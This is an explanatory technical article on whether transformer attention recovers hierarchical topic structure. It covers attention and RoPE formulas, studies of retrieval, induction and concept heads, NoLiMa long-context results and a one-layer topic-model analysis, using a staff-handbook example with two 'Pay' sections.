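# Hierarchical Topic Structure in Transformer Attention, and Proposals for Hierarchical Attention and Outlines

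## Nested topics and how attention works

A document has hierarchical topic structure when its subjects form a tree, with each section belonging to a larger one, as in a table of contents. A topic here is any subject that makes some words more likely than others in a stretch of text. For example, a passage about wages will probably contain "salary" and "monthly". A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, takes in a document as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), without this tree. It relates the tokens through attention, which compares them in pairs and passes information between them. Researchers disagree about how much of the nesting this process recovers. Some have redesigned attention to follow a document's hierarchy, while others leave it unchanged and give the model an outline or a tree of summaries.

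### Two sections headed "Pay"

A staff handbook shows the difficulty on a small scale. Its chapter on leave has two sections, and each has a subsection on pay:

- Leave
  - Parental leave
    - Pay: "Employees receive full pay for the first 12 weeks and half pay for the next 12."
  - Sick leave
    - Pay: "Employees receive full pay for the first 6 weeks and half pay for the next 6."

The two passages share every word except the numbers, and neither mentions parents or illness. Suppose an employee asks, "How many weeks of full pay do I get if I am ill?" The words "weeks", "full" and "pay" occur in both passages and "ill" occurs in neither, so a search for matching words cannot choose between them. The right answer is six weeks because of the heading two levels up. Here that heading is only a few words away, but in a real handbook, with subsections on eligibility and medical certificates in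 between, it might be pages away.

The handbook example shows the difference between grouping, nesting and finding, which discussions of document structure often conflate. Grouping means putting text on the same topic together, so the two Pay passages belong in the same group, perhaps with the chapter on salaries. Nesting means recording which topic contains which, for example that one Pay passage belongs to sick leave and sick leave belongs to leave. Finding means using that record to pick out the passage that answers a question. Success at one is weak evidence of success at another. Good grouping can even make finding harder, because it draws the two Pay passages together. A model might hold an accurate internal record of the tree and still answer from the wrong branch, or it might answer correctly without a tree by using the last leave heading before the passage.

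### From tokens to attention weights

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. English tokens mostly correspond to whole words, but tokenizers split words more in other languages. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a German title with 12 words and 27 tokens. The context window is the stretch of tokens the model can use for a prediction, and it can hold hundreds of thousands of words or more.

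Each token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learned in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer, which used vectors of 512 numbers. An embedding takes no account of context, so "Pay" under "Parental leave" starts with the same vector as "Pay" under "Sick leave". Attention can make the two vectors differ by adding information from other tokens. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a standard example, the word "it" in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". To represent "it" properly, the model has to draw on information from "chicken". If the sentence ended in "too wide", the model would have to draw on "road" instead.

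The mechanism gives every token three roles. The model multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query stands for the token whose vector the model is updating, the key stands for a token under comparison with it, and the value is the information that the compared token contributes. For the token at position $i$ and another at position $j$, the attention score and the attention weight are

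$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each vector. The right-hand formula is the softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The output for token $i$ is the sum of the value vectors $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight $\alpha_{ij}$. The condition $m \le i$ restricts the softmax to token $i$ and earlier tokens, as in models that generate text from left to right. An encoder, which processes a finished text, compares each token with all the others.

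Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more entries tend to give larger products. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products push the softmax into a region where its gradients, which training uses to adjust the matrices, are nearly zero.

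As a toy example of the formula, suppose the handbook contains only four heading words, "Parental", "Pay", "Sick", "Pay", in that order, and we are updating the last one. Suppose also that training has produced matrices with $d_k = 4$ that give "Pay" the query (2, 0, 1, 0). This query matches strongly with words that name a kind of leave and weakly with words about money. "Parental" and "Sick" share the key (2, 0, 0, 0), and "Pay" has the key (0, 0, 2, 0).

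| Position | Token | Dot product with the query | Score (divided by 2) | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parental | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Pay | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.13 |
| 3 | Sick | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.37 |
| 4 | Pay | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.13 |

The new vector for the last "Pay" takes 37% of its content from "Parental" and 37% from "Sick". This head has gathered the right sort of information, kinds of leave, but has not determined which branch applies. A token also need not match itself best. "Pay" scores lower with "Pay" than with "Sick" because queries and keys come from different matrices, which training can set to reward any relation that helps prediction.

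Each such calculation, with its own three matrices, is called a head. A layer runs several heads in parallel and combines their outputs, so one head can link a subsection to a kind of leave while another links a verb to its subject. The original transformer used eight heads per layer, each with queries and keys of 64 numbers, in stacks of six layers. Jurafsky and Martin put current models at 12 to 96 layers or more. After each layer, a small network transforms every token's vector separately and passes the results to the next layer, which therefore compares vectors that already carry context. A stack of layers might do what one round of pairwise comparison cannot. For example, if an early layer had mixed "Sick" into the right "Pay", a later layer could match a question about illness to that "Pay" directly.

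Attention also connects any two tokens in a single step, however far apart they are, while older recurrent networks had to carry information along one token at a time. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a left-to-right model compares about five billion pairs per head for 100,000 tokens. Vaswani and colleagues also noted that a weighted average over many positions blurs them, and they used multiple heads partly to counteract this.

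### Position: distance without depth

The tie between "Parental" and "Sick" arose because the score does not depend on a token's position. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) states the general property that, in an attention layer with no position mechanism and no left-to-right restriction, shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way but does not otherwise change them. The left-to-right restriction tells a model which tokens came earlier, but not precisely how much earlier. Vaswani and colleagues fixed this by adding a vector of sines and cosines, computed from the token's position, to each embedding.

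Most later models use a different method, rotary position embedding or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and turns the point about the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. Turning two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the difference between their turns affects the score. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, with $R(\phi)$ a rotation by the angle $\phi$ and $\theta$ the turn per position,

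$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q_m\big)^{\top}\big(R(n\theta)\,k_n\big) = q_m^{\top}\,R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\,k_n$$

The positions now enter only through $n-m$, the distance between the tokens. Each pair of numbers turns at its own speed. In the classic version, pair $r$, counting from zero, turns by $10000^{-2r/d_k}$ radians per position, so the early pairs are sensitive to small distances and the later ones to large distances.

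In the toy calculation, $d_k = 4$ gives two speeds, 1 radian and 0.01 radian per position. "Sick" stands one place before the last "Pay", so its dot product is multiplied by $\cos 1 = 0.54$. "Parental" stands three places before, so its dot product is multiplied by $\cos 3 = -0.99$. The head now puts more weight on the right branch, with 0.35 on "Sick", 0.02 on "Parental" and 0.32 on each "Pay".

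It does so by distance alone, which is an unreliable stand-in, partly because the score does not always fall with distance. At six places back, "Parental" would have had a factor of $\cos 6 = 0.96$ and outscored the adjacent "Sick". Su and colleagues list a dependency between tokens that decays as they move apart among RoPE's useful properties. Li accepts this as a tendency when many speeds combine, but shows that it is not guaranteed for a particular query, key, head and distance.

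The distance between tokens, even measured perfectly, does not determine how topics are nested. Suppose the handbook's next chapter, "Expenses", begins right after the passage on sick pay. The last word of that passage is then one step from "Expenses", an unrelated heading, and eighteen steps from the "Sick" in the heading that governs it. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (Xiang, 2026) makes the general point that a sequence of $n$ tokens has $n-1$ gaps, each of which may or may not contain a paragraph break. The same sequence can therefore be divided into paragraphs in $2^{n-1}$ ways, which is more than half a million for twenty tokens.

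Other common ways of representing position also don't encode outline level. RoPE is the predominant method, according to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), and Li's inventory of published designs, current to August 2026, supports this for open models released after 2022. One exception is BLOOM, which uses ALiBi to lower each score by a penalty proportional to distance. Another is Kimi K3, which has no explicit position encoding and represents order through a recurrent mechanism that gradually decays older information. Li lists the missing outline level among the field's unsolved problems, and gives the folder structure of a code repository as one example of what a single sequence coordinate cannot express.

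Besides position encoding, a transformer can also learn what headings, blank lines and section numbers such as "2.1" signal, since these are tokens too. The counting argument shows that reading order does not fully determine the hierarchy but, as Xiang acknowledges, leaves open what a transformer actually uses.

### The argument for explicit hierarchy

The case for supplying the tree directly rests on four premises:

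1. Attention scores tokens by similarity.
2. That similarity is mostly an overlap of words.
3. Similarity can group text by topic but cannot nest one topic inside another.
4. Models make poor use of text that lies far from the question.

If all four hold, standard attention should mix up the two Pay passages, and the problem should get worse as the handbook gets longer. The proposed remedy is to build the hierarchy into the attention pattern or the model's input text.

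The talk of similarity comes from ordinary descriptions of attention. Jurafsky and Martin first present attention as a sum of earlier embeddings weighted by their similarity to the current one, and *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes normalized similarities between queries and keys. But Jurafsky and Martin call their version a simplification and then add the learned matrices. Those matrices determine what counts as similar, and in the toy calculation they paired "Pay" with "Sick". The formula therefore does not support the claim about word overlap, which only tests on trained models can settle.

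*HDT* (He, Flicke and colleagues, 2024) proposes a transformer built around document sections and says that existing models typically treat their context as a "flat" sequence of tokens. *HiCI* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds segment-level summaries to attention and says that the structuring of information from local to global "remains largely implicit". Both statements are weaker than the premise, because structure that the design leaves implicit may still form in training. *HDT* grants that transformers can in principle learn to generalize hierarchically, but objects that this takes extremely long training, as Murty and colleagues (2023) found.

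The claim about distant text has the broadest support of the four. He and colleagues cite evidence that performance depends on where in the input the relevant information sits, and Zeng and colleagues warn that accepting longer inputs does not make a model reliable over long ranges. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because more text gives each query more candidates, which interfere with one another. This interference is a separate problem from distance. A longer handbook moves the sick-pay passage further from the question, but it also adds Pay sections, for jury service or study leave, that resemble the right one. A tree might help with one problem and do little about the other.

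The conclusion also requires evidence that supplying a hierarchy works better than spending the same effort on ordinary training, and the premises do not provide it. It requires a usable tree as well, and meeting transcripts, unlike handbooks, do not come with headings. A bad outline could lead the model to choose the wrong branch with more confidence than it would have without an outline.

Hierarchy could be useful even if most of the premises were false. For example, He and colleagues expected it to help models learn better from the same amount of data and to reduce computation and memory use. It reduces both because a model that compares tokens mainly within their own sentence or section skips most of the pairs. This reduction does not depend on standard attention failing to recover the tree, so a hierarchical model that runs faster than a standard one with equal accuracy is not evidence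 that the standard one missed the nesting.

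## Whether attention matches words or meanings

The second premise in the case for explicit hierarchy is that attention works like keyword search, matching a question to a passage mainly by the words they share. Search engines have long ranked text in roughly this way, using formulas such as BM25, which gives a passage credit for each of the question's words it contains, with more credit for rarer words. If attention were a looser form of BM25, it would fail on the employee's question, which has "ill" where the handbook has "sick".

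### What the formula allows

In the toy calculation "Pay" matched "Sick" better than it matched itself, and a little algebra shows how general this is. Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be the vectors that enter a layer, and let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ be the matrices that produce queries and keys. Before scaling, the score is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top M x_j, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K$$

If $M$ were the identity matrix, the score would be the plain dot product of the two vectors, and in the first layer a word would tend to match its own repeats. But training sets $M$, which need not be the identity. Suppose "ill" has the vector (1, 0) and "sick" has (0, 1), so their plain dot product is zero. If $M$ has a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere, a query from "ill" scores 1 with "sick" and 0 with another "ill".

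After the first layer the vectors also carry context, so a word's key can change with its position in the text, and different words can have similar keys. A high score between two tokens deep in the network is therefore weak evidence that the words themselves match.

### Heads that copy exact tokens

Some heads do match literally. The best-known are induction heads, which let a model repeat a sequence it has already seen. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, by Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), gives the example of "waxwing", a bird whose name a tokenizer may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears a second time, an induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and raises the probability that "ax" comes next. This takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer adds a record of the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector at "ax" records that it follows "w". The query from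 the second "w" then matches that record. Even this literal match depends on context, because the head finds "ax" by the token before it.

Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for similar heads in long inputs and called them retrieval heads. To find them, they hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long irrelevant text (the "haystack") and asked a question that the sentence answers. As the model writes each token of its answer, the method checks which input token has the head's largest attention weight. The head counts as copying if that token lies in the evidence and is the same as the token the model is writing. In the notation of Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, the retrieval score of a head $h$ is

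$$\text{RetrievalScore}(h) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(g_h,\,k) \in T} \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $T$ is the set of tests, $k$ is the evidence and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that the head copied. If the evidence has ten tokens and the head copies four of them, it scores 0.4 on that test. Ma and Okazaki used 20 input lengths of up to 5,000 tokens, with the evidence at ten depths in each. They counted a head as a retrieval head if it scored at least 0.1 in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, or 0.05 in their other models.

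They then trained each model to prefer its normal answers to the ones it gave with these heads switched off. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's score on HELMET, a collection of long-input tasks, rose from 46.4 to 48.7, compared with 47.2 when the training switched off other heads. Qwen3-8B gained less, and switching off random heads worked about as well (45.9 against 45.6). Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between the models to how much each one concentrates its copying in a few heads.

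These results show that copying heads matter, but they don't show that attention in general works by copying. The retrieval score can only find copying, because a head that located the right passage by its meaning would score zero if the answer used different words. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each head by how much weight the question's tokens put on the relevant passages, whatever the model then writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also among the top 32 copying heads. Switching off these 32 heads made the model fail almost completely on the needle test, while switching off the 32 copying heads did much less damage.

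Zhang, Yin and colleagues also used the heads to rank passages. On CLIPPER, a set of claims to check against whole books, the attention weights of Llama-3.1-8B placed 97.0% of the relevant passages in the top five, compared with 83.7% for BM25, a keyword search method, and 90.0% for a strong embedding model, which compares passages as vectors. The heads had been chosen on a different dataset, so the result was not fitted to CLIPPER. They did have an advantage over BM25, since the model read all the passages together. Still, a mechanism that only counted shared words would be unlikely to beat BM25 by 13 points. BM25's score also shows that shared words are often enough to find the relevant passages for ordinary questions.

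### Heads that copy concepts

Feucht and colleagues found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or names as units. Their test prompt contains random tokens, then a name several tokens long, then the same random tokens again, so that the name should come next. They ran the model on this prompt and on a version in which other random tokens replaced the first half, leaving nothing to copy. They then inserted one head's output from the first run into the second and measured the change in probability of the name's second token. A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of the name's first token, so a head that raises the probability of the second before the model has written the first is probably carrying the whole name. To find ordinary token-copying heads, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

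The two scores picked out mostly different heads in each of four models. The token heads and concept heads also attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b was about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads put their weight on "window" and the concept heads on "ane". The vector at the last token can contain the meaning of the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues then replaced each head's output with its average over unrelated text, which removes what the head contributes to the task. In each task, Llama-2-7b saw a list of ten words and had to complete a second list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. Without the concept heads, the model got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy. Without the token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still copy English words and translate.

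With 32 token heads switched off, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy exactly. It dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b, with the same number of heads off, turned a Python loop into a one-line expression with the same meaning. The models could evidently carry the content of a passage without its exact tokens, and the token heads normally kept the wording exact.

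The evidence is stronger for what concept heads carry than for how they find it. The two lists keep the same order, so a model could locate the next word partly by its place in the list. The two kinds of head were also less clearly separated in Pythia-6.9b, which had the least training data of the four models. A test of whether attention can find evidence by meaning needs a question that shares no words with the evidence and whose order doesn't help locate it.

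### Removing the shared words

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that keeps the needle-in-a-haystack design but asks questions that share almost no words with the evidence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) adapts this benchmark. In one example from the adaptation, the evidence is "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years", and the question is "Which character cannot eat Brandade?" The model has to supply the facts that brandade contains fish and that vegans don't eat fish. An easier version asks about fish-based meals, which needs one inference instead of two.

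Modarressi and colleagues found that about 7% of the words in NoLiMa's questions also occur in the evidence, compared with about 90% in the original needle test. They made 58 pairs of question and evidence and hid the evidence from each pair at 26 depths in each of five haystacks of text from books, which gives 7,540 tests for each input length. They ran models that accept at least 128,000 tokens.

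On short inputs, the best models answered nearly every question. GPT-4o scored 99.3%, which keyword matching alone could not explain. At 32,000 tokens, its score fell to 69.7%, and all but two of the models scored less than half of what they had on short inputs. Missing knowledge cannot explain the decline, because a model's knowledge of brandade, for example, does not depend on the length of the input.

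### Attending to one word and writing another

Researchers can also use NoLiMa to find the heads that retrieve by meaning. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, start from the fact that a head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, while its value and output matrices determine what it adds to the vector that passes to the next layer. If a text links Yuki to the Eiffel Tower and the question calls for Yuki's name, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki". The retrieval score would miss that head because the attended word is not the word in the answer.

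Gema and colleagues measure what each head writes. For an answer token $y$, the contribution that a head makes from input token $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \; u_y^{\top} W_O v_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$, $v_j$ is its value vector and $W_O$ is the output matrix. The vector $u_y$ comes from the model's final step, which turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token. In one illustration, a head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but adds almost nothing to the score for "Yuki", while another puts only 0.08 there and adds 1.3. A method based only on attention weights would choose the first head, though the second contributes far more to the answer. The full score takes a head's contributions from the evidence and subtracts its contributions from an equal amount of other text, so that heads which raise the answer's score wherever they attend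 do not rank highly.

A head can write a different word from the one it attends to in two ways. Its matrices can learn a fixed association, such as turning "Paris" into "France", or an earlier layer can add the other word to the vector the head attends to. An arbitrary link like the one between Yuki and the tower can't come from training, so an earlier layer must have added "Yuki" to the vector at "Tower". In a left-to-right model, this works only if "Yuki" comes before "Tower".

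To check that these heads matter, Gema and colleagues disabled them by replacing their queries with average ones, then measured answers on NoLiMa with ROUGE-L, which scores overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. Disabling the top 50 of these heads cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.401 to 0.000, while disabling the top 50 copying heads cut it only to 0.292 and disabling random heads changed it little. With 50 of these heads disabled, five of the six models fell to nearly zero and Qwen3-32B fell to about 0.1. The models could still recall memorised facts and do simple arithmetic, so these heads are not needed for every task.

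Disabling heads that push toward the right answer is bound to lower that answer's score, so Gema and colleagues also tested whether their result was circular. When they disabled heads that push toward the answer mainly from text outside the evidence, retrieval hardly suffered. A version of their method that used only attention weights was about as effective in two of the models and better in Gemma-3-27B when they disabled many heads. Measuring the written content therefore made detection more reliable, but not always stronger.

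Disabling the heads they found also lowered scores on the literal needle test in five of the six models, though always by less than on NoLiMa. The network thus appears to use some of the same heads for literal and non-literal retrieval. These experiments used inputs of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and the one-inference questions, so they explain how non-literal retrieval succeeds at short lengths better than why it fails at long ones.

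### Ranking passages with untrained keys and queries

If attention can find evidence by meaning, the queries and keys of an ordinary model should already carry some of that information. Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026), in *UNREAL*, tested this on Nemotron-3-Nano, a language model from NVIDIA. They split each NoLiMa text into chunks of about 140 tokens and ranked the chunks without training anything for the purpose. For each head they averaged the key vectors over a chunk and the query vectors over the question, and took the dot product of the two averages. The score of chunk $i$ in layer $\ell$, with $H_\ell$ heads, is the mean of these products:

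$$s_i^{\ell} = \frac{1}{H_\ell} \sum_{h=1}^{H_\ell} \bar{q}^{\,\ell,h} \cdot \bar{k}_i^{\,\ell,h}$$

The ranking found the evidence more often than chance. Since the questions and the evidence share almost no words, the signal must come largely from meaning. Beating chance is a modest result, but the test was also crude. It averaged over all heads and tokens, while Gema and colleagues had found retrieval concentrated in a small share of the heads.

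Kinderman and colleagues next trained a selector with fewer than 500,000 parameters, leaving the model unchanged. The selector ranks the chunks using the model's internal vectors and passes only the best ones back to the model as text. At 128,000 tokens, this raised NoLiMa accuracy from 1.0% with the full text to 24.8%. The internal vectors therefore held usable information about where the evidence was, but the model made almost no use of it when reading the full text. The selector had some help from keywords, since it also reads five chunks that BM25 picked.

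*Attention Reveals More Than Tokens*, by Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2025), reports the same gap between locating evidence and using it. They hid pairs of facts in long texts, such as Nancy's age and how much younger Quinn is than Nancy, and asked for Quinn's age. The models often left Nancy's age out of their written reasoning even when it was among the parts of the input they attended to most. Feeding the most-attended facts back to Llama-3.2-3B raised its accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 14% to 57%.

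A general measure of similar meaning doesn't solve the harder NoLiMa questions either. Banerjee and colleagues ranked the lines of the text with an embedding model and measured how much they had to retrieve to be sure of including the evidence. For questions that need two inferences, they had to retrieve 1,900 characters of a 10,000-character text and about 202,000 characters of a million-character one, roughly a fifth both times. A sentence about a vegan isn't very similar to a question about a fish dish, in words or in subject, so a model needs a learned relation to connect them.

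### How the two kinds of match fare in longer inputs

Accuracy falls less as the input grows when the question shares words with the evidence. When Modarressi and colleagues asked direct questions that reused the evidence's words, Llama 3.3 70B stayed close to its short-input accuracy at 32,000 tokens, while its accuracy on the NoLiMa questions fell steeply. This is the cleanest comparison because only the question changed. Shared words can also mislead the model. Scores dropped further when Modarressi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword.

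Newer models show a similar pattern, though the comparison is looser. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports the accuracy of two small models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a question-answering task that does not exclude shared words:

| Model | Task | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
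| Qwen2.5-7B | QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

As the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B lost 87% of its NoLiMa score but only 12% of its QA-1 score. The tasks differ in more than their wording, so the lack of shared words between the question and the relevant text in NoLiMa does not explain the whole gap.

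Larger models can do far better. Banerjee and colleagues extended NoLiMa to inputs of up to a million characters, roughly 200,000 tokens, and required models to cite the lines that support their answers. In a version with a second sentence that supplies the linking fact, Gemini 3 Flash cited the main evidence 99.5% of the time and GPT-5 95.1%. The open models ranged from 78.5% for GLM-5.2 to 11.8% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, with GPT-OSS-120B at 26.1%. Citing evidence is a stricter test than answering, but such large differences among models that all use attention suggest that the weakness depends heavily on training and design.

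Attention can therefore match words by meaning, contrary to the keyword premise, but it tends to do so less easily than it matches identical words. A capable model should connect "ill" with "sick" in a short handbook. In a long one, a weaker model is more likely to miss the relevant passage if the employee writes "ill" instead of "sick". This complicates the argument for outlines, because a heading adds words as well as structure. If an outline that repeats "Sick leave" beside the right passage improves an answer, the extra matching words might be the cause, and a test of nesting has to rule that out.

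## How a single attention layer learns topics

Under the third premise, attention can group text by topic but cannot nest one topic inside another. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) gives a mathematical account of the grouping, working out what a network with one attention layer learns from artificial documents in which every word has a known topic. The documents come from a topic model, a statistical tool older than the transformer. The account also suggests that a network could learn a link like the one between "ill" and "sick" because the two words tend to occur in the same documents.

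### Topic models

A topic model makes the idea of a topic exact by treating it as a probability distribution over words. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced the best-known one, usually shortened to LDA. It describes an imaginary procedure for writing a document:

1. Choose the document's length.
2. Choose a mixture of topics, such as 70% pay and 30% leave. The mixture comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which can favour mixtures of only a few topics.
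3. For each word, draw a topic from the mixture, then draw a word from that topic's distribution.

If $\theta_z$ is the share of topic $z$ in the document, the probability of the word $w$ at any position is

$$p(w \mid \theta) = \sum_z \theta_z \, p(w \mid z)$$

Suppose "weeks" has probability 0.10 under pay and 0.02 under leave. In the 70/30 document its probability is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.076. In practice, researchers work backward from a collection of real documents, searching for the topics and mixtures that make those documents most probable. Words that often occur in the same documents end up in the same topic.

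Blei and colleagues call LDA a three-level hierarchical model, but the levels are the collection, the document and the word. The topics form a flat list, with none nested inside another. LDA also ignores word order, so shuffling a document's words leaves its probability unchanged.

### The documents, the task and the network

Li and colleagues simplified LDA for their proofs. Their vocabulary has $T$ topics with $v$ words each, and no word belongs to two topics. Each document uses $\tau$ topics, chosen at random from the $T$. Each word in the document is generated by picking one of those $\tau$ topics uniformly at random, then picking one of that topic's words uniformly at random. The proofs assume infinitely long documents, so word frequencies match these probabilities exactly.

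The network learns to predict the original word at a selected share $p_m$ of the positions, 15% in the experiments. The training procedure replaces 80% of the selected words with a mask token and 10% with random words, and leaves the other 10% unchanged.

The network has one attention layer and omits some standard parts, such as the connection that normally carries a token's vector around the layer. In the analysis of attention, each word's embedding is a vector with a single 1 in that word's own place, so the embeddings hold no information about topics. The prediction for word $u$ at position $i$ is then, apart from a constant,

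$$\hat{y}_i(u) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \, W_{u,\,w_j}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $w_j$ is the word at position $j$ and $W$ is the value matrix. Each entry of $W$ is the amount by which seeing one word raises the prediction of another.

### Values first, keys and queries later

Training all the matrices together is hard to analyse because the effects of the value matrix and the attention weights depend on each other. Li and colleagues noticed that training can split into two stages. In a one-layer model trained on artificial documents, only the value matrix grew during the first 400 or so steps. The key and query matrices stayed near zero, so every position got nearly the same attention weight. The key and query matrices then grew while the size of the value matrix levelled off.

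The value matrix is learned before the key and query matrices because their gradients have different factors. The gradient for the keys contains the query matrix, and the gradient for the queries contains the key matrix, so if both matrices start near zero, both gradients do too. The gradient for the values instead contains the attention weights, which always sum to one. Li and colleagues therefore solved two easier problems, first finding the best value matrix with uniform attention and then the best attention weights with that value matrix fixed.

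In the first problem, the best value matrix has one block per topic, provided that training includes a slight penalty on large entries. Every pair of words from the same topic has the same high value, and every pair from different topics has the same low value. The gap between them is

$$W_{\text{same}} - W_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{v\,\big(1-(1-p_c)\,p_m\big)}$$

where $p_c$ is the chance that a picked word stays as it was. For example, take two topics of three words each, with the masking rates from the experiments. The theorem gives these values, with the predicted word in the rows and the word in the document in the columns:

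| | salary | wage | bonus | sick | parental | absence | mask token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salary | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| wage | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| bonus | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| sick | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| parental | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
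| absence | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

After masking, a long document about leave only is about 87% leave words, 12% mask tokens and just under 1% stray pay words. With uniform attention, the prediction for "sick" is about 0.317 from the leave words plus 0.017 from the mask tokens, or one third. For "salary", the small positive contributions cancel the −0.02 from the leave words, giving zero. The layer's output therefore identifies the document's topic and spreads the prediction evenly over that topic's three words.

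Attention adds little here, because Li and colleagues found that training only the value matrix gave a loss only slightly higher than training everything. The likely reason is that mask tokens are indistinguishable without word order, so attention can help only where a real word remains visible. Suppose a document is half about pay and half about leave, and the word "sick" is picked for prediction but left unchanged. Uniform attention predicts each of the six words with a probability of about one sixth. If attention from "sick" gives leave words three times as much weight as pay words, the probability of each leave word rises to about one quarter.

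The second problem asks how strong this preference should be. Let $a$ be the weight a word puts on a different word from its own topic, divided by the weight it puts on a word from another topic. Let $b$ be the same ratio for another occurrence of the same word. The best weights satisfy

$$\lambda_1(\tau-1) \;<\; \frac{v-1}{v}\,a + \frac{1}{v}\,b \;<\; \lambda_2 T$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ depend only on the masking rates. Once documents mix enough topics, the lower limit exceeds one, so attention within a topic is stronger on average. The upper limit exists because some picked positions hold random words, and extreme attention to a random word's topic would spoil the prediction there. The proof assumes that the number of topics grows without limit, both overall and, more slowly, in each document.

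The theorem does not determine $a$ and $b$ separately, because a value matrix with uniform blocks adds up the attention on a whole topic. It therefore makes no difference whether "sick" attends to "parental" or to another "sick".

Without the penalty on large entries, the value matrix sometimes becomes diagonal, so that each word raises only its own prediction score. Li and colleagues proved that attention then goes mainly to repeats of the same word. In their experiments, the average weight was 0.092 on the same word, 0.0019 on other words from its topic, and 0.0026 on words from other topics. The same layer, trained on the same kind of data, can therefore group words by topic or match identical words, depending on the solution training reaches.

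The two stages also depend on initialisation and learning rate, and are usually not visible with default settings. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) studied this dependence in a one-layer model, using artificial sequences patterned on "cat sat on the mat", where "cat" helps predict what follows and "sat" does not. They fixed the share of attention on the informative words and trained only the matrices that turn attended words into predictions. With those matrices kept separate, as in ordinary transformers, the loss came close to zero with only 20% of the attention on informative words, and attention above 40% helped little. When they let keys and queries learn faster, attention became sharper but predictions hardly changed. Weak attention between words on the same topic is therefore poor evidence that a model has failed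 to learn the topic, because the values may already hold it.

### Topics in the embeddings

The embeddings can also encode the topics. Li and colleagues fixed uniform attention, removed the effect of the value matrix and trained only the embeddings. In the best solution, the inner product of two embeddings is larger on average for words from the same topic than for words from different topics. The difference between these averages equals the gap in the value matrix, which is 0.385 in the six-word example.

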